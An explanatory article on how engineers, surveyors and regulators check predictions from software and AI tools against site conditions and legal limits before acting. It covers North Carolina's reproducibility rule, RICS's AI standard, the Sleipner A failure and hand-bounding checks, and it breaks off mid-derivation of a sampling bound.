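# Checking model predictions against site conditions and legal limits before acting

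## From a model's output to an action on site

Engineers, surveyors and safety staff decide where a crew digs, how deep a beam has to be and which road junction gets money next year. Software now supplies much of the information behind these decisions. What it returns is called model output, and may be a predicted number, a ranking, a design, a schedule or a recommended action. Before anyone acts on the output, someone has to compare it with site conditions (the ground, existing structures, buried pipes and cables, and traffic), with what a crew can practically build, and with the law. They also have to consider what else the work will disturb. Then they accept, change or reject the output.

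Who checks a model's predictions depends on the job. A structural engineer checks the analysis of a frame, while a surveyor compares the ground levels assumed in a design with the measured ones, which may differ by half a metre. On riskier jobs, a second person not involved in the work repeats some of the checks. One named person, often a licensed engineer, usually makes the final check. *Engineering Firms Remain Resilient Amid Growing Economic Uncertainty* (2026), a survey by the American Council of Engineering Companies, found that 96% of firms in the United States have positions that require a Professional Engineer licence.

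Checking starts at a desk when the output arrives, continues on site, and leads to the sign-off, where a named person records their decision to accept the output and let the action proceed. Changes after sign-off get expensive. On some jobs, crews keep measuring while they work and stop if a reading passes a trigger level, a value set in advance.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

Suppose a road authority has a model that ranks its 600 junctions by the number of injury crashes expected at each. The model predicts 4.2 injury crashes a year at one junction. The authority also has an automated planning tool, which uses predictions to propose actions that optimise a given objective. The tool recommends adding a turning lane there and predicts that the lane will reduce injury crashes to 2.9 a year.

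The 4.2 is a prediction of what will happen if the junction stays as it is. The 2.9 is also a prediction, but a harder one to make, because it depends on the effect of a lane that nobody has built. "Build a turning lane" is a recommendation, so it also depends on the goal somebody chose for the tool. An authority that wants to avoid the most crashes per pound could get a different recommendation from one that wants to protect cyclists, even with the same 4.2. There is no decision until someone accountable at the authority chooses to build the lane, build something else, or leave the junction alone.

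These may all appear in one row of a table on a screen, where they are easy to read as a single finding. The software can also blur them by writing its output into shared records. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, suggests looking at what a system may read and what it may write. In Samsami's account, a system that can write into an asset register or a project's document store is no longer just advisory, because other people and programs will treat what it wrote as settled fact. Suppose the road authority's tool could enter the turning lane straight into next year's works programme. A designer would find it there and start drawing, and the authority would have begun to act without anyone having decided to build the lane.

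The professional bodies insist that a person must make the decision. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* says that the authority to approve or sign off work is personal and cannot be delegated to tools. Engineering New Zealand's July 2025 guidance for its members says that AI cannot sign off work or replace site investigation, physical inspection or peer review.

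### Four kinds of tool

Numerical analysis is the oldest of the tools in common use. To make a finite element model of a building frame, an engineer divides the frame into many small elements, gives each its stiffness, and adds the loads and supports. A computer then solves the resulting equations for the movements and forces. The physics is explicit, so errors often come from how the engineer describes the frame, for example by assuming that a column base cannot rotate when the real one can. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) describes the manual work of turning design intent into such a model as slow and error-prone, and researchers are now building software agents to do it.

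A trained predictive model contains no such physics. Its developers fit it to past records, and it returns an estimate for a new case, as the junction model does with crashes. In construction, according to Samsami, the output is typically an image classification or a single figure for a cost or duration. How far the estimate can be trusted depends on how closely the new case resembles the records. A model's range of validity is the set of conditions under which it has been shown to work.

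An optimiser searches possible designs or plans for good ones. The engineering consultancy Arup uses one to find ways of bringing a property's carbon emissions to net zero. Arup's D'Arcangelo explained in ASCE's *Engineering firms could add AI roles to organizational charts* (2026) that there are billions of possible combinations. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the better candidates and recombines them over many rounds, narrows these to a few thousand "viables" and ranks them on cost and efficiency. This takes hours instead of the months it used to take. But a design is viable only under the constraints someone entered, so if nobody entered the gas main, the optimiser will treat the ground above it as available.

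The newest kind is the language-model agent. A language model continues a text with what it estimates to be the most probable words. It can therefore produce a confident sentence about a building code without having consulted the code, as Samsami points out. In an agent, such a model carries out a task using documents and tools. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, tested agents on 85 tasks of the kind that engineering firms bill for. One task is to size the cables for 32 electrical circuits. Another is to produce a three-dimensional model of all the overhead services for a hall with 128 equipment cabinets. The cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers must reach everything they should without running into each other.

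The best configuration that Han and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 50.6% on average, at about $17 a task. This score is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary work, and it doesn't mean that half the jobs came out right. On the 44 tasks that engineers wrote from start to finish, an agent earns partial credit for each item it gets right on a weighted marking list, so a package with a wrong key number can still earn many points. The team made the other tasks hard on purpose, redesigning each one until a leading agent could no longer get close to full marks.

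In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on engineering questions. The best model, now more than a year old, averaged above 4.3 out of 5. The researchers warn that many evaluations confuse producing an answer with producing something usable. They exclude local code adoption and the responsibility that comes with an engineer's stamp because, they argue, no benchmark can supply the context or the liability.

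Neither test includes a site visit. Han and colleagues grade a design against the project documents, the codes and the physics. If the drawings put a column two metres from where it stands, an agent could follow them and get full marks. Some researchers focus instead on making the agent's work easier to inspect. *StructureClaw* (2026) has structural-engineering agents leave a lasting chain of records that a reviewer can follow, and explicitly does not claim to replace professional judgement.

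### Verification and validation

The column in the wrong place is an instance of a distinction that engineers drew long before language models. In its note of July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, asks firms to distinguish verification, which checks that an output is correct, from validation, which confirms that it is suitable for its purpose. (The note is a little loose with its own terms: it also describes AI outputs as preliminary inputs requiring "verification", where it seems to mean both.)

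To verify the model's output of 4.2, a reviewer reruns the method on the same inputs and checks that the result is 4.2. The reviewer also checks the inputs, such as whether the traffic count came from this junction or the next one along, and whether someone entered a weekday figure where the model expects an average over the whole week. If these checks pass, the reviewer knows that the method yields 4.2 from these inputs, but not whether 4.2 is a good prediction.

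Whether a model is valid depends on what the authority uses its predictions for, even if every calculation is correct. If the model overpredicts crashes by 30% at every junction, it is still valid for choosing which of the 600 junctions to look at, because their order stays the same. But the error matters a good deal when the authority is deciding whether a turning lane is worth its cost. The true figure would be about 3.2 crashes a year, and the same proportional cut would prevent 1.0 of them a year instead of the predicted 1.3, so the model's figures would not be valid for justifying the lane.

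The opposite failure happens when a model with an excellent record elsewhere returns nonsense because someone loaded last decade's road layout. Ten minutes of verification might catch that error, but no amount of validation in other towns would.

### What a reviewer asks

Checking a prediction for a particular site involves four questions. The first is whether the model describes that site. In its guidance on managing infrastructure, Engineering New Zealand says that AI-assisted maintenance priorities need to be calibrated to local conditions and reviewed against physical inspection records. Crash predictions need the same checks. Since the crash records ended, the junction may have had new signals installed, or a supermarket may have opened on the corner.

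The next step is to check whether the action can be carried out. A turning lane needs enough width, and building it may require moving a water main. The contractor also has to keep traffic flowing past the excavation for weeks.

The reviewer also has to ask whether the action is lawful. Here that could depend on who owns the verge, which consents the authority needs and what the design standards require. Some legal limits restrict where things can be built. One of Han and colleagues' tasks, for example, is to lay out a campus and its roads around protected strips beside wetlands.

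The last check is for other effects of the action. A wider junction takes longer to cross on foot. If the new lane shortens the queue, drivers who now avoid the junction may come back to it, and the model's 4.2 will then be based on outdated traffic data.

If a crew clearly can't build the lane, or the law clearly forbids it, the proposal stops, however good the prediction is. The other two questions, about the fit between model and site and about side effects, are matters of degree, so someone has to judge how much misfit or disturbance is too much. Nobody has yet answered any of the four questions for the invented junction.

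### How widely firms use these tools

Survey estimates of AI use differ, mostly because the surveys count different things. The broadest survey for construction is the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026), which had 1,883 responses from construction professionals around the world in the first quarter of 2026. About two-thirds reported some use of AI, up from just over 50% a year earlier, but most of that use was limited. About 39% were at the stage of early pilots, 19% used AI regularly in specific processes (12% the year before), and only about 4% had spread it widely through the organisation.

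*Dampened Expectations* (2026), a survey of 951 respondents by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), found that 61% of firms either use AI or plan to invest more in it, up from 44%. The survey also found that 45% use AI for office and administrative work, 23% for estimating and 20% for design or preconstruction. In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 67% of contractors named estimating and bidding as an area where AI will have the greatest impact on their own firm, and 62% named scheduling and planning.

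European statistics show much lower AI use among builders. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that the share of construction companies using AI in 2025 was generally below 12%, compared with 20% of companies in all sectors and 40% in professional and scientific services, which include engineering consultancies. Part of the gap with the surveyors' figures probably comes from who answers a professional body's questionnaire.

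Counting workers gives yet another result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 43.5% of American construction workers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, down from 51.4% a quarter earlier but up from 37.4% a year earlier. The eight-point fall in three months looks more like noise than like people giving up the tools. The measure would also count a foreman who has a chatbot tidy an email.

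Design firms are further along. Informed Infrastructure's *Latest Economic Study Shows Continued Optimism, But Concerns Persist* reports that nearly half of American engineering firms have an AI strategy, up 18 points in a year, while 22% have no strategy and don't plan to develop one. Jain (2026), in *Engineering Firms Report Rebounding Economic Confidence, Accelerating AI Investment*, describes a January 2026 survey of 628 executives in which more than half said their firms were investing in staff dedicated to AI. The highest figures come from a survey that Arup commissioned. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* reports that 36% of the engineers, architects and planners surveyed use AI every day and more than 80% use it at least weekly.

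The surveys suggest that most firms in the field have tried AI and that about a fifth of construction firms use it regularly on the work itself, with European builders well below that. The surveys asked about AI, a label that mostly excludes finite element packages and conventional crash models, so more model output needs checking than these percentages imply. Staff may not be ready to check it. One respondent quoted by Storey and colleagues was worried that newly qualified staff were already using AI and "blindly trusting it".

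### Four views of how to check

People who agree on the four questions still disagree about how to organise the checking. Some think the professional who signs must be able to reproduce the result, since the North American rule of responsible charge requires that person to have controlled the work and be able to answer for its decisions. Others would match the checking to the risk, with a quick read for a reworded summary and a full independent review for a bridge design. A third group would have software test every proposal against the physical and legal constraints first, then have people review what the software cannot settle. A fourth group is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it, and considers human review a weak safeguard until someone has measured how much output the reviewers can check.

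## The view that the signing professional must be able to reproduce the result

A licensed engineer in North America who seals a drawing assures the public that a competent person controlled the work. People who drive over a bridge can't check its beams, so they rely on someone who could. On the strictest view of checking, nobody should therefore sign work they could not have produced. An engineer who couldn't have designed a beam will struggle to notice that it is too shallow, or to explain the design later to a client or a court.

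This view permits extensive use of software. For example, a program may size all 400 beams in a building, provided that the engineer who seals the drawings could have sized them without it.

### Responsible charge

The legal basis for this view is responsible charge, which the *Model Law* (2023) of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering or surveying work. The licensing boards of the US states and territories draft this model legislation together through NCEES.

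States define "responsible charge" differently. *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code defines it as independent control and direction of the work, and excludes financial liability from its meaning. In Alabama, the Administrative Code's *330-X-2* adds legal responsibility for the work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is stricter about timing. Its *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, and looking over finished drawings is not enough. An engineer who first sees a design when a tool returns it complete can review it but, by NSPE's definition, was never in responsible charge of it.

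North Carolina has the most developed version. Its board used to let licensees take charge only of their own employees' work. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that since May 2024 they may also supervise subcontractors, but with heavier duties. A licensee must have and use the authority to change or reject the work throughout. The licensee must also know the work's scope and limits, be able to answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions, and accept full responsibility. If anyone doubts this, the licensee must prove it from records.

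Tripp, the board's lawyer, also reprints a ten-question test of responsible charge that a former board member wrote for engineers who supervise people. Some of the questions also apply to software. An engineer can ask whether they spent enough time on the work to understand its details, whoever or whatever did it. But the question of whether the engineer trained the individuals involved has no good answer when a vendor trained the model on data the engineer has never seen.

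### What North Carolina requires

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applied this rule to AI in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), licensees may give an AI system only data that they have verified as accurate and complete, and nobody may change the data without the licensee's knowledge. For the road authority's junction model, an engineer would have to confirm beforehand that the traffic count came from the right junction. A live feed that updated the count overnight would breach the guidelines unless the engineer knew about the update.

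The licensee has to keep control throughout the job, reviewing work in progress as well as the final product, with the power to change or reject either. An engineer using a tool that produces a finished design in one step might comply by splitting the task, approving the loads before the tool sets the layout and the layout before it sizes the members.

The records must cover the inputs, outputs, calculations and processing methods, the licensee's assessment of the tool, and the steps taken to validate its results. The licensee bears the burden of proof, so an engineer who checked everything but kept no records could still fail to meet it.

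The most demanding requirement is that the licensee "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The board requires only the ability, so an engineer who could size the 400 beams doesn't have to size them all again. It also rules out only AI, so an engineer may reproduce an AI system's frame design with a conventional finite element package. But the board doesn't define AI, and it is unclear whether a statistical crash model would count as AI.

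The requirement is easier to meet with some tools than with others. If the predicted fall from 4.2 to 2.9 injury crashes a year at the junction comes from multiplying 4.2 by a published factor of 0.69 for turning lanes, an engineer can reproduce it on paper. Nobody could do so if the 2.9 came from a neural network that used aerial photographs and ten years of crash records.

The board also tells licensees not to use AI on projects for which they lack established competence. An engineer may therefore use AI to work faster but not to move into a new field.

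### Regulators who ask for less

Other bodies hold the professional just as responsible but do not require them to be able to reproduce the result. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reports that the member boards adopted a joint position statement on AI at their annual meeting that August. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the text to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not Idaho law. Under the statement, licensees must perform independent checks before acting on an AI output, and the results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data sources and assumptions. An engineer could satisfy this by comparing the output with measurements, without being able to derive it.

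The American Society of Civil Engineers does not prescribe any method of checking. Its *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement or be held accountable, and that the civil engineer must keep responsibility for the work.

In Canada, Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells its members to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables. Under its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), they must show due diligence in confirming that a result is accurate and appropriate. The comparison considerably weakens the case for requiring engineers to reproduce a result, because they use table values every day that they couldn't derive themselves. It also slightly overstates AI's reliability, since a printed table gives the same value every time and has usually been checked before publication,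 while a language model's answer may change from one run to the next.

Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, is more specific. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires members to test a tool on problems with known answers, see how its output responds to changed inputs, document what they did, and then verify outputs independently "using traditional methods or professional judgment". The "or" means an engineer can accept a result without recalculating it. PEGNL also accepts that full verification may be impractical for tools whose logic nobody can inspect, including most of those built on language models, and expects more human review to compensate.

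Newfoundland is stricter than North Carolina on disclosure. Its members must tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable, which North Carolina's guidelines don't mention. But of all these bodies, only North Carolina's board requires licensees to be able to reproduce the output.

### The engineer who sealed a design after a quick look

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), NSPE's ethics board considered an experienced environmental engineer who checks AI work unevenly. The engineer has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired. The engineer uses AI software for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool the engineer has never used before.

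The engineer checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but only skims the plans. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations.

The ethics board ruled that the use of AI for the report was partly ethical. The engineer had checked the text properly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board found it acceptable to use AI to draft the plans but unethical to seal them, because the engineer had not kept responsible charge over the tool and its output.

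The board also found no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. Its reasoning is hard to follow, because earlier in the opinion it writes that AI shaped the report and plans so fundamentally that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure.

This case only partly supports the view that engineers must be able to reproduce what they sign. The ethics board accepted a text that the engineer had not written, and compared the checking to reviewing an intern's draft. It did not ask whether the engineer could have produced the plans unaided. The engineer, whom the board describes as having "strong technical expertise", probably could have. The errors got through because the engineer barely looked at the plans, so being able to reproduce a design does not prevent errors if the engineer doesn't use that ability.

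### Documentation and liability

An engineer's files can show whether they reproduced the result. In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) imagines two engineers who submit identical steel connection designs for the same mid-rise building. Both used machine learning to predict the forces the connections must resist.

One engineer's file contains hand calculations that agree with the model wherever a formula gives the answer directly. Where no formula does, the engineer has calculated conservative upper and lower bounds. The file also records where the engineer overruled the model and why, and restricts the model's use to certain steel grades, standard connection types and two kinds of frame. Any competent engineer could repeat the design from this file without the model.

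The other engineer typed the building's geometry into a vendor's website and copied the results onto the drawings. That engineer's file contains screenshots, a few spot checks and the vendor's claim of 95% reliability.

Naser argues that a court would probably treat the first design as a professional service. A claimant would then have to show negligence, meaning that the engineer fell below the standard of care expected of a competent professional in similar circumstances. The second design looks more like a bought product. Under strict liability, a claimant could win by showing that the product was defective, however carefully the engineer had followed the vendor's instructions. The engineer might also be accused of "plan stamping", or sealing other people's work without exercising judgement, and professional insurance might not cover a product claim.

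These are thought experiments by an engineer, and the steel is the same in both. No court has adopted Naser's distinction. In *The Engineer's Dilemma*, Naser (2025) acknowledges that there is little case law on machine learning in engineering. He suggests that American courts might judge a model as they judge expert evidence, by asking whether others have tested and reviewed the method and whether the field accepts it. A model could meet all these criteria even if no engineer could reproduce its output.

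The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, consultants, licensing bodies, and the insurance and legal professions. All the groups held that engineers remain responsible for what they deliver, however they use AI.

### Sleipner A

The best historical argument for independent calculation comes from Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. Its concrete base, 110 metres high, consisted of 24 large cells side by side. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells. These were open at the top, so seawater filled them and pressed outwards on their walls. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord to prepare it for the deck when a tricell wall failed. The base sank within 18 minutes and broke up. Nobody was hurt, but Collins, Vecchio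 and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. An inquiry by the owner, Statoil, found that the analysis gave shear forces (forces that tend to slide one part of a wall past the next) of only 53% of the correct values in the area that failed (*STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991).

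NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) explains how this could happen. Computers of the time couldn't handle a finer model of the whole platform, so the elements were few and large, and some were skewed. The type of element used in the NAFEMS study calculates stress at a single point, its middle. Under this loading, that stress equals the average across the wall when the element is rectangular but not when it is skewed, and a mesh similar to the designers' gave an error of about 48% at that point.

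Yet the shear force hardly needs a computer. Water presses evenly on the wall, and by symmetry each end carries half the load. For a pressure *p* on a wall of length *L*, the shear at each end is

V = pL / 2

The simplified wall in the NAFEMS study is 5 metres long, so each end carries the load on 2.5 metres of it. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 640 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end carries about 1,600 kilonewtons for every metre of the wall's height. A model that returned 53% of this would give about 850 kilonewtons. An engineer with a calculator could have spotted the difference in a few minutes.

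The designers made manual checks, but only at the locations the software flagged as critical after analysing thousands of them under hundreds of loadings. Collins and colleagues explain that the software never flagged the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the wall's strength. The project's expensive formal quality assurance also missed the errors.

Collins and Vecchio later analysed the wall as built, using software based on years of laboratory tests on reinforced concrete. They predicted failure under 62 metres of water, compared with an estimated 65 metres in the accident.

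Sleipner is weaker evidence that reproducing the whole design would have saved the platform. The wall had to carry 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should have withstood 105 metres. The strength formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure at 120 metres, so an engineer who repeated the strength check with it would have passed the wall. Statoil's inquiry also concluded that calculating the forces correctly would not have been enough to produce a correct design, because the joint needed a separate, detailed analysis.

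North Carolina's wording would not have helped much either. The program that miscalculated the shear was conventional finite element software, which the board would let an engineer use to reproduce an AI result.

### Models that nobody can reproduce

Firms often buy a model because it does something their staff can't. For example, no engineer could repeat the search that Arup's optimiser makes for ways to reach net zero. If engineers had to reproduce a result before signing it, Arup would have to give up the tool or pretend that they had. According to Naser, an engineer who uses a model that the building codes don't cover risks a negligence claim, but ignoring a proven model out of caution can hold back better engineering.

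Reproducing a result in full can also cancel the tool's time saving. If the tool produces a design in two hours and recalculating it takes 40, the job takes 42 hours instead of 40. Supporters of this view can answer that North Carolina requires only the ability to reproduce the result, but an ability that nobody uses fades and is hard to prove. The ACEC Research Institute warns that AI is changing how engineers develop professional judgement, and an engineer who has never sized a beam by hand may not be able to start checking a software result that looks odd.

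People who hold this view have a better reply: the engineer can reproduce the result by a simpler method. For an optimiser, that means checking the design it chose without repeating the search. An engineer can confirm that Arup's chosen package reaches net zero and check its cost, which is enough to show that the plan works. These checks don't show that the plan is the cheapest, so the engineer shouldn't sign a claim that it is.

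### Bounding the answer by hand

In structural work, the simpler method often gives limits that the right answer must lie between. Take a beam that spans 8 metres and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. If its ends can rotate freely, the bending moment at the middle is

wL² / 8 = 20 × 64 / 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres

If the ends can't rotate at all, it is

wL² / 24 = 20 × 64 / 24 = 53 kilonewton-metres

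Real connections are somewhere between these extremes, so the software's answer should be too, as long as neighbouring spans don't bend the beam further. An answer of 95 is plausible, but 300 suggests that someone has entered the wrong load or span. This check takes minutes, so the engineer keeps most of the saving from using the software. Collins and colleagues hold that engineers should always do such calculations, because doing them improves understanding as well as catching errors.

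But a threefold range is too wide to catch every error as large as Sleipner's. If the true moment were 120 and the model returned 53% of it, the result of 64 would still pass. Shear is easier to check. With an even load and identical ends, each end of this beam carries half the load, or 80 kilonewtons, however stiff the connections are. The tricell wall was similar, so a sum this simple would have exposed the error there.

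An engineer also has to know whether an estimate errs on the safe or the unsafe side. In the NAFEMS calculations for the tricell, the hand estimate of the bending moment was about 14% above the refined computer result, which is on the safe side. The hand estimate of the axial force, which acts along the length of the wall, was about 10% too low, which NAFEMS classes as non-conservative, or unsafe.

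Designing to the safe limit isn't always possible. For the beam it takes some extra steel, but a platform base with walls that are too thick won't float or won't stay stable under tow. Sleipner's designers had trimmed the curved outer walls from 500 millimetres to 490. Even so, engineers designed the replacement base with slide-rule-era methods, because correcting the software would have taken too long. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and a contractor had built most of the structure. The new base received its deck in April 1993, 20 months after the sinking, whereas the original had taken about three years to design and build. The engineers did have earlier hand-designed platforms to work from.

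Bounding works for beams because forces have to balance, but no such law governs crashes. If the average junction with similar traffic has 3.5 injury crashes a year and the model predicts 4.2, the engineer can't tell from the arithmetic which estimate is better. Accepting the model only when it agrees with the average would throw away any information it adds about this particular junction. The engineer has to rely on how well the model has predicted crashes elsewhere. Newfoundland's regulator would probably accept that, given enough documentation and review. North Carolina's board would not accept it if the board counts the model as AI and means its guidelines literally.

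## The view that checking should match the risk

People who want checking to match the risk think a model's output should get more checking when a mistake in it could do more harm. If an engineering office has 40 hours a week to check 200 outputs, an even split gives each one 12 minutes, which is more than a reworded summary needs and far too little for a bridge beam. They would spend a minute checking the summary and a day checking the beam, because a mistake in the beam could kill someone.

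People who hold this view would also avoid testing the same thing twice. An engineer who has tested a program on 30 beams with known answers has good reason to trust it on another beam of the same kind. The engineer can then spend the time checking the loads and supports, which change with every job. The tests justify trust only for the kinds of beam tested, so someone has to record what those were.

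Under this view, a road authority could also use models that North Carolina's rule would exclude, such as a neural network whose crash predictions it can test only against later crashes.

### What surveyors must do

The most detailed rules of this kind apply to surveyors. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets them out for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). They became mandatory for RICS members and RICS-regulated firms worldwide on 9 March 2026.

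The rules cover only AI output that has a "material impact" on a surveying service. To decide whether output meets that test, a surveyor asks whether it can influence the service and, if so, how. Pullinger and Rowlands give examples that would count, such as a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on when writing a report, or a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault.

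Influence isn't quite the same as risk. A lease summary and advice on where to open up a cracked wall both have a material impact, but only the advice about the wall could lead to someone being injured. Ward (2026), in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*, points out that the member or firm decides for itself whether its tool has a material impact. If it decides that the tool does, it must record that decision and the reasons. The standard doesn't require a record of the opposite decision, so a firm that wrongly decides its tool has no material impact may leave nothing for anyone to check later.

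Before using a tool that does matter, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the best way to do the task. It must consider the alternatives, the data risks and what would happen if the output were wrong or biased. A standing policy can meet this requirement, so the firm needn't repeat the assessment for every job. The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems, listing each one's purpose, date of first use and next review date.

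A separate risk register covers biased or wrong output, gaps in what the firm knows about a system, and what happens to the data the firm uploads. For each risk, the firm records the likelihood and impact, a rating such as red, amber or green, how much risk it will accept, and its plan for managing the rest. Staff must review the register at least every quarter.

A firm buying an AI system must ask the supplier in writing how accurate, relevant and diverse the training data is, what known gaps it has, and what liability the supplier accepts. If the supplier won't answer, the firm can still buy the system, but it must record the missing information as a risk. The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the system for its purpose, though it could apparently meet this duty by recording that nobody had tested it.

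According to RICS's summary of the standard, firms are responsible for the registers and supplier checks, while individual members must understand how AI systems work and fail. Both are responsible for deciding whether an output is reliable.

### The written decision on reliability

A named, suitably qualified surveyor must write this decision, or supervise whoever does, and accept responsibility for using the output. If software analyses thermal images of a house and recommends opening up the north wall to look for damp, the surveyor starts with the assumptions, for example that someone took the images on a cold, dry morning.

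The surveyor next identifies any concerns about the software's reliability and the reason for each. For example, the supplier may have trained the software mostly on modern brick houses, while this one has thick stone walls. The surveyor then considers whether anything could lessen the concern, such as taking moisture readings on the walls that the software cleared.

Finally, the surveyor weighs the effect of the concerns and states whether the output is fit for its intended purpose. In this case, the output might be good enough for choosing which wall to open first but not for telling the buyer that the other walls are dry. If the surveyor decides that an output can't reasonably be used as intended, they must tell the client in writing and give the reasons.

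The decision takes a fair amount of writing, and a firm with thousands of outputs couldn't do it for each one. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that doing so would generally be neither necessary nor proportionate. Firms that automate their output or produce it in high volume must instead take regular dip samples, which are random selections that someone checks in full. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, defending the standard for RICS, stress that the firm is still accountable for every output, including those nobody looked at.

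The exception depends on volume, so it could cover thousands of outputs that could each hurt someone. RICS sets no sample size either. The law firm CMS expects the standard to inform negligence claims against surveyors, and suggests in *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) that norms for dip sampling may emerge with practice. Until they do, each firm has to decide how many outputs to check.

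### Graded checking in British Columbia

Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's engineering regulator, ties checking more directly to harm in its 2024 advisory, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice*. Ontario's regulator has also adopted the advisory as a guideline. British Columbia's engineers must already write a risk assessment for all professional work, identifying the hazards, how likely they are and how bad the consequences would be. The advisory adds questions to ask when the work involves AI.

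One question is whether anyone can fully check the output before acting on it. An engineer can check a single suggested beam size, but probably not a condition score for every pipe in a city. The engineer also considers what a wrong output could do to the public, property or the environment. Other questions are what data the vendor trained the tool on, whether the vendor has validated it and will show the results, and whether the engineer can validate it for this particular use. If the engineer can validate it, they have to decide how often to do so and who is qualified to do it.

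The advisory also asks whether the engineer could have produced the same result by conventional methods. A no counts as one consideration in the risk assessment, whereas in North Carolina it would rule the result out. The two regulators are closer on dangerous work. If a project involves safety or environmental risks, Engineers and Geoscientists BC advises against relying on AI output unless the engineer understands the processes and reasoning behind it. Read strictly, this advice would rule out using a neural network to choose which junctions to make safer.

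The amount of checking increases with the stakes. If AI only tidies the grammar of a report and an engineer reviews the text, a record may not be needed. If AI produces results or design decisions, the engineer must document them as thoroughly as hand calculations and keep the records for at least ten years. This work also requires documented checks, and the risk assessment may require more of them. If the assessment finds that the work is high-risk, a separate engineer or geoscientist must review it independently.

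On a footbridge project, the same AI tool could fall under all these arrangements. An engineer might use it to polish the covering letter, estimate how many people will cross each day, and size the main beams. The letter needs a read-through, and the estimate needs a documented check, perhaps against a count at a nearby crossing. The beams would probably need the independent review, since people could die if they failed.

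### Testing a tool on known answers

Engineers and Geoscientists BC recommends periodically checking design software on a problem whose answer the engineer already knows from a textbook, a past project or a hand calculation. The engineer logs the date, who ran the test and any correction needed. For AI, the log may also need the tool's make and version, and the inputs and outputs for a range of test cases.

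Testing a range of inputs matters because some models' outputs change sharply when the inputs change slightly. The regulator warns that this can happen even with "static" AI, its term for a system that the developer locks after training. The 8-metre beam from the hand calculation has a bending moment of 160 kilonewton-metres when its ends can rotate freely. With a span of 8.1 metres, the moment would be 164. A model that returned 160 for the first span and 210 for the second would pass a test that used only the 8-metre span.

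"Dynamic" AI keeps learning in use, so last month's test may no longer describe how it behaves. Engineers and Geoscientists BC says that the output of such a system may need validating at every use, which removes most of the benefit of testing once. Language models don't fit neatly into either group. A model may answer the same request differently the second time even if it has learned nothing in between, and the vendor may replace it without asking the customer. A firm that uses a language model for design work should at least run each test case several times and repeat the tests when the version changes.

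Version records help with ordinary software too. Bentley, which sells structural design software, publishes a list of defects with the first build each one affected and the build that fixed it. One defect made a check report the wrong tensile capacity, which is how hard a member can be pulled before it fails. An engineer who logged the build used on each job can find the designs that may need another look instead of going through them all. Another defect made the calculated wind load depend on the units the user entered, so someone who ran every test in metric couldn't have found it.

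A firm that keeps using the software version it once tested also keeps that version's errors. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), a British scheme that lets professionals raise safety concerns anonymously, reports a concern that outdated design software may be producing incorrect and possibly unsafe results (CROSS, 2025). Updating the software means repeating the tests, but this usually costs less than leaving the old errors in place, especially if the firm has saved the test cases and can run them automatically.

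### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a surveying firm has an AI system grade the condition of 12,000 roofs from drone photographs. A surveyor picks 60 at random, inspects them and agrees with every grade. The firm wants to know how many of the other grades could still be wrong.

If a fraction *p* of all the grades is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong grade is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

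(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

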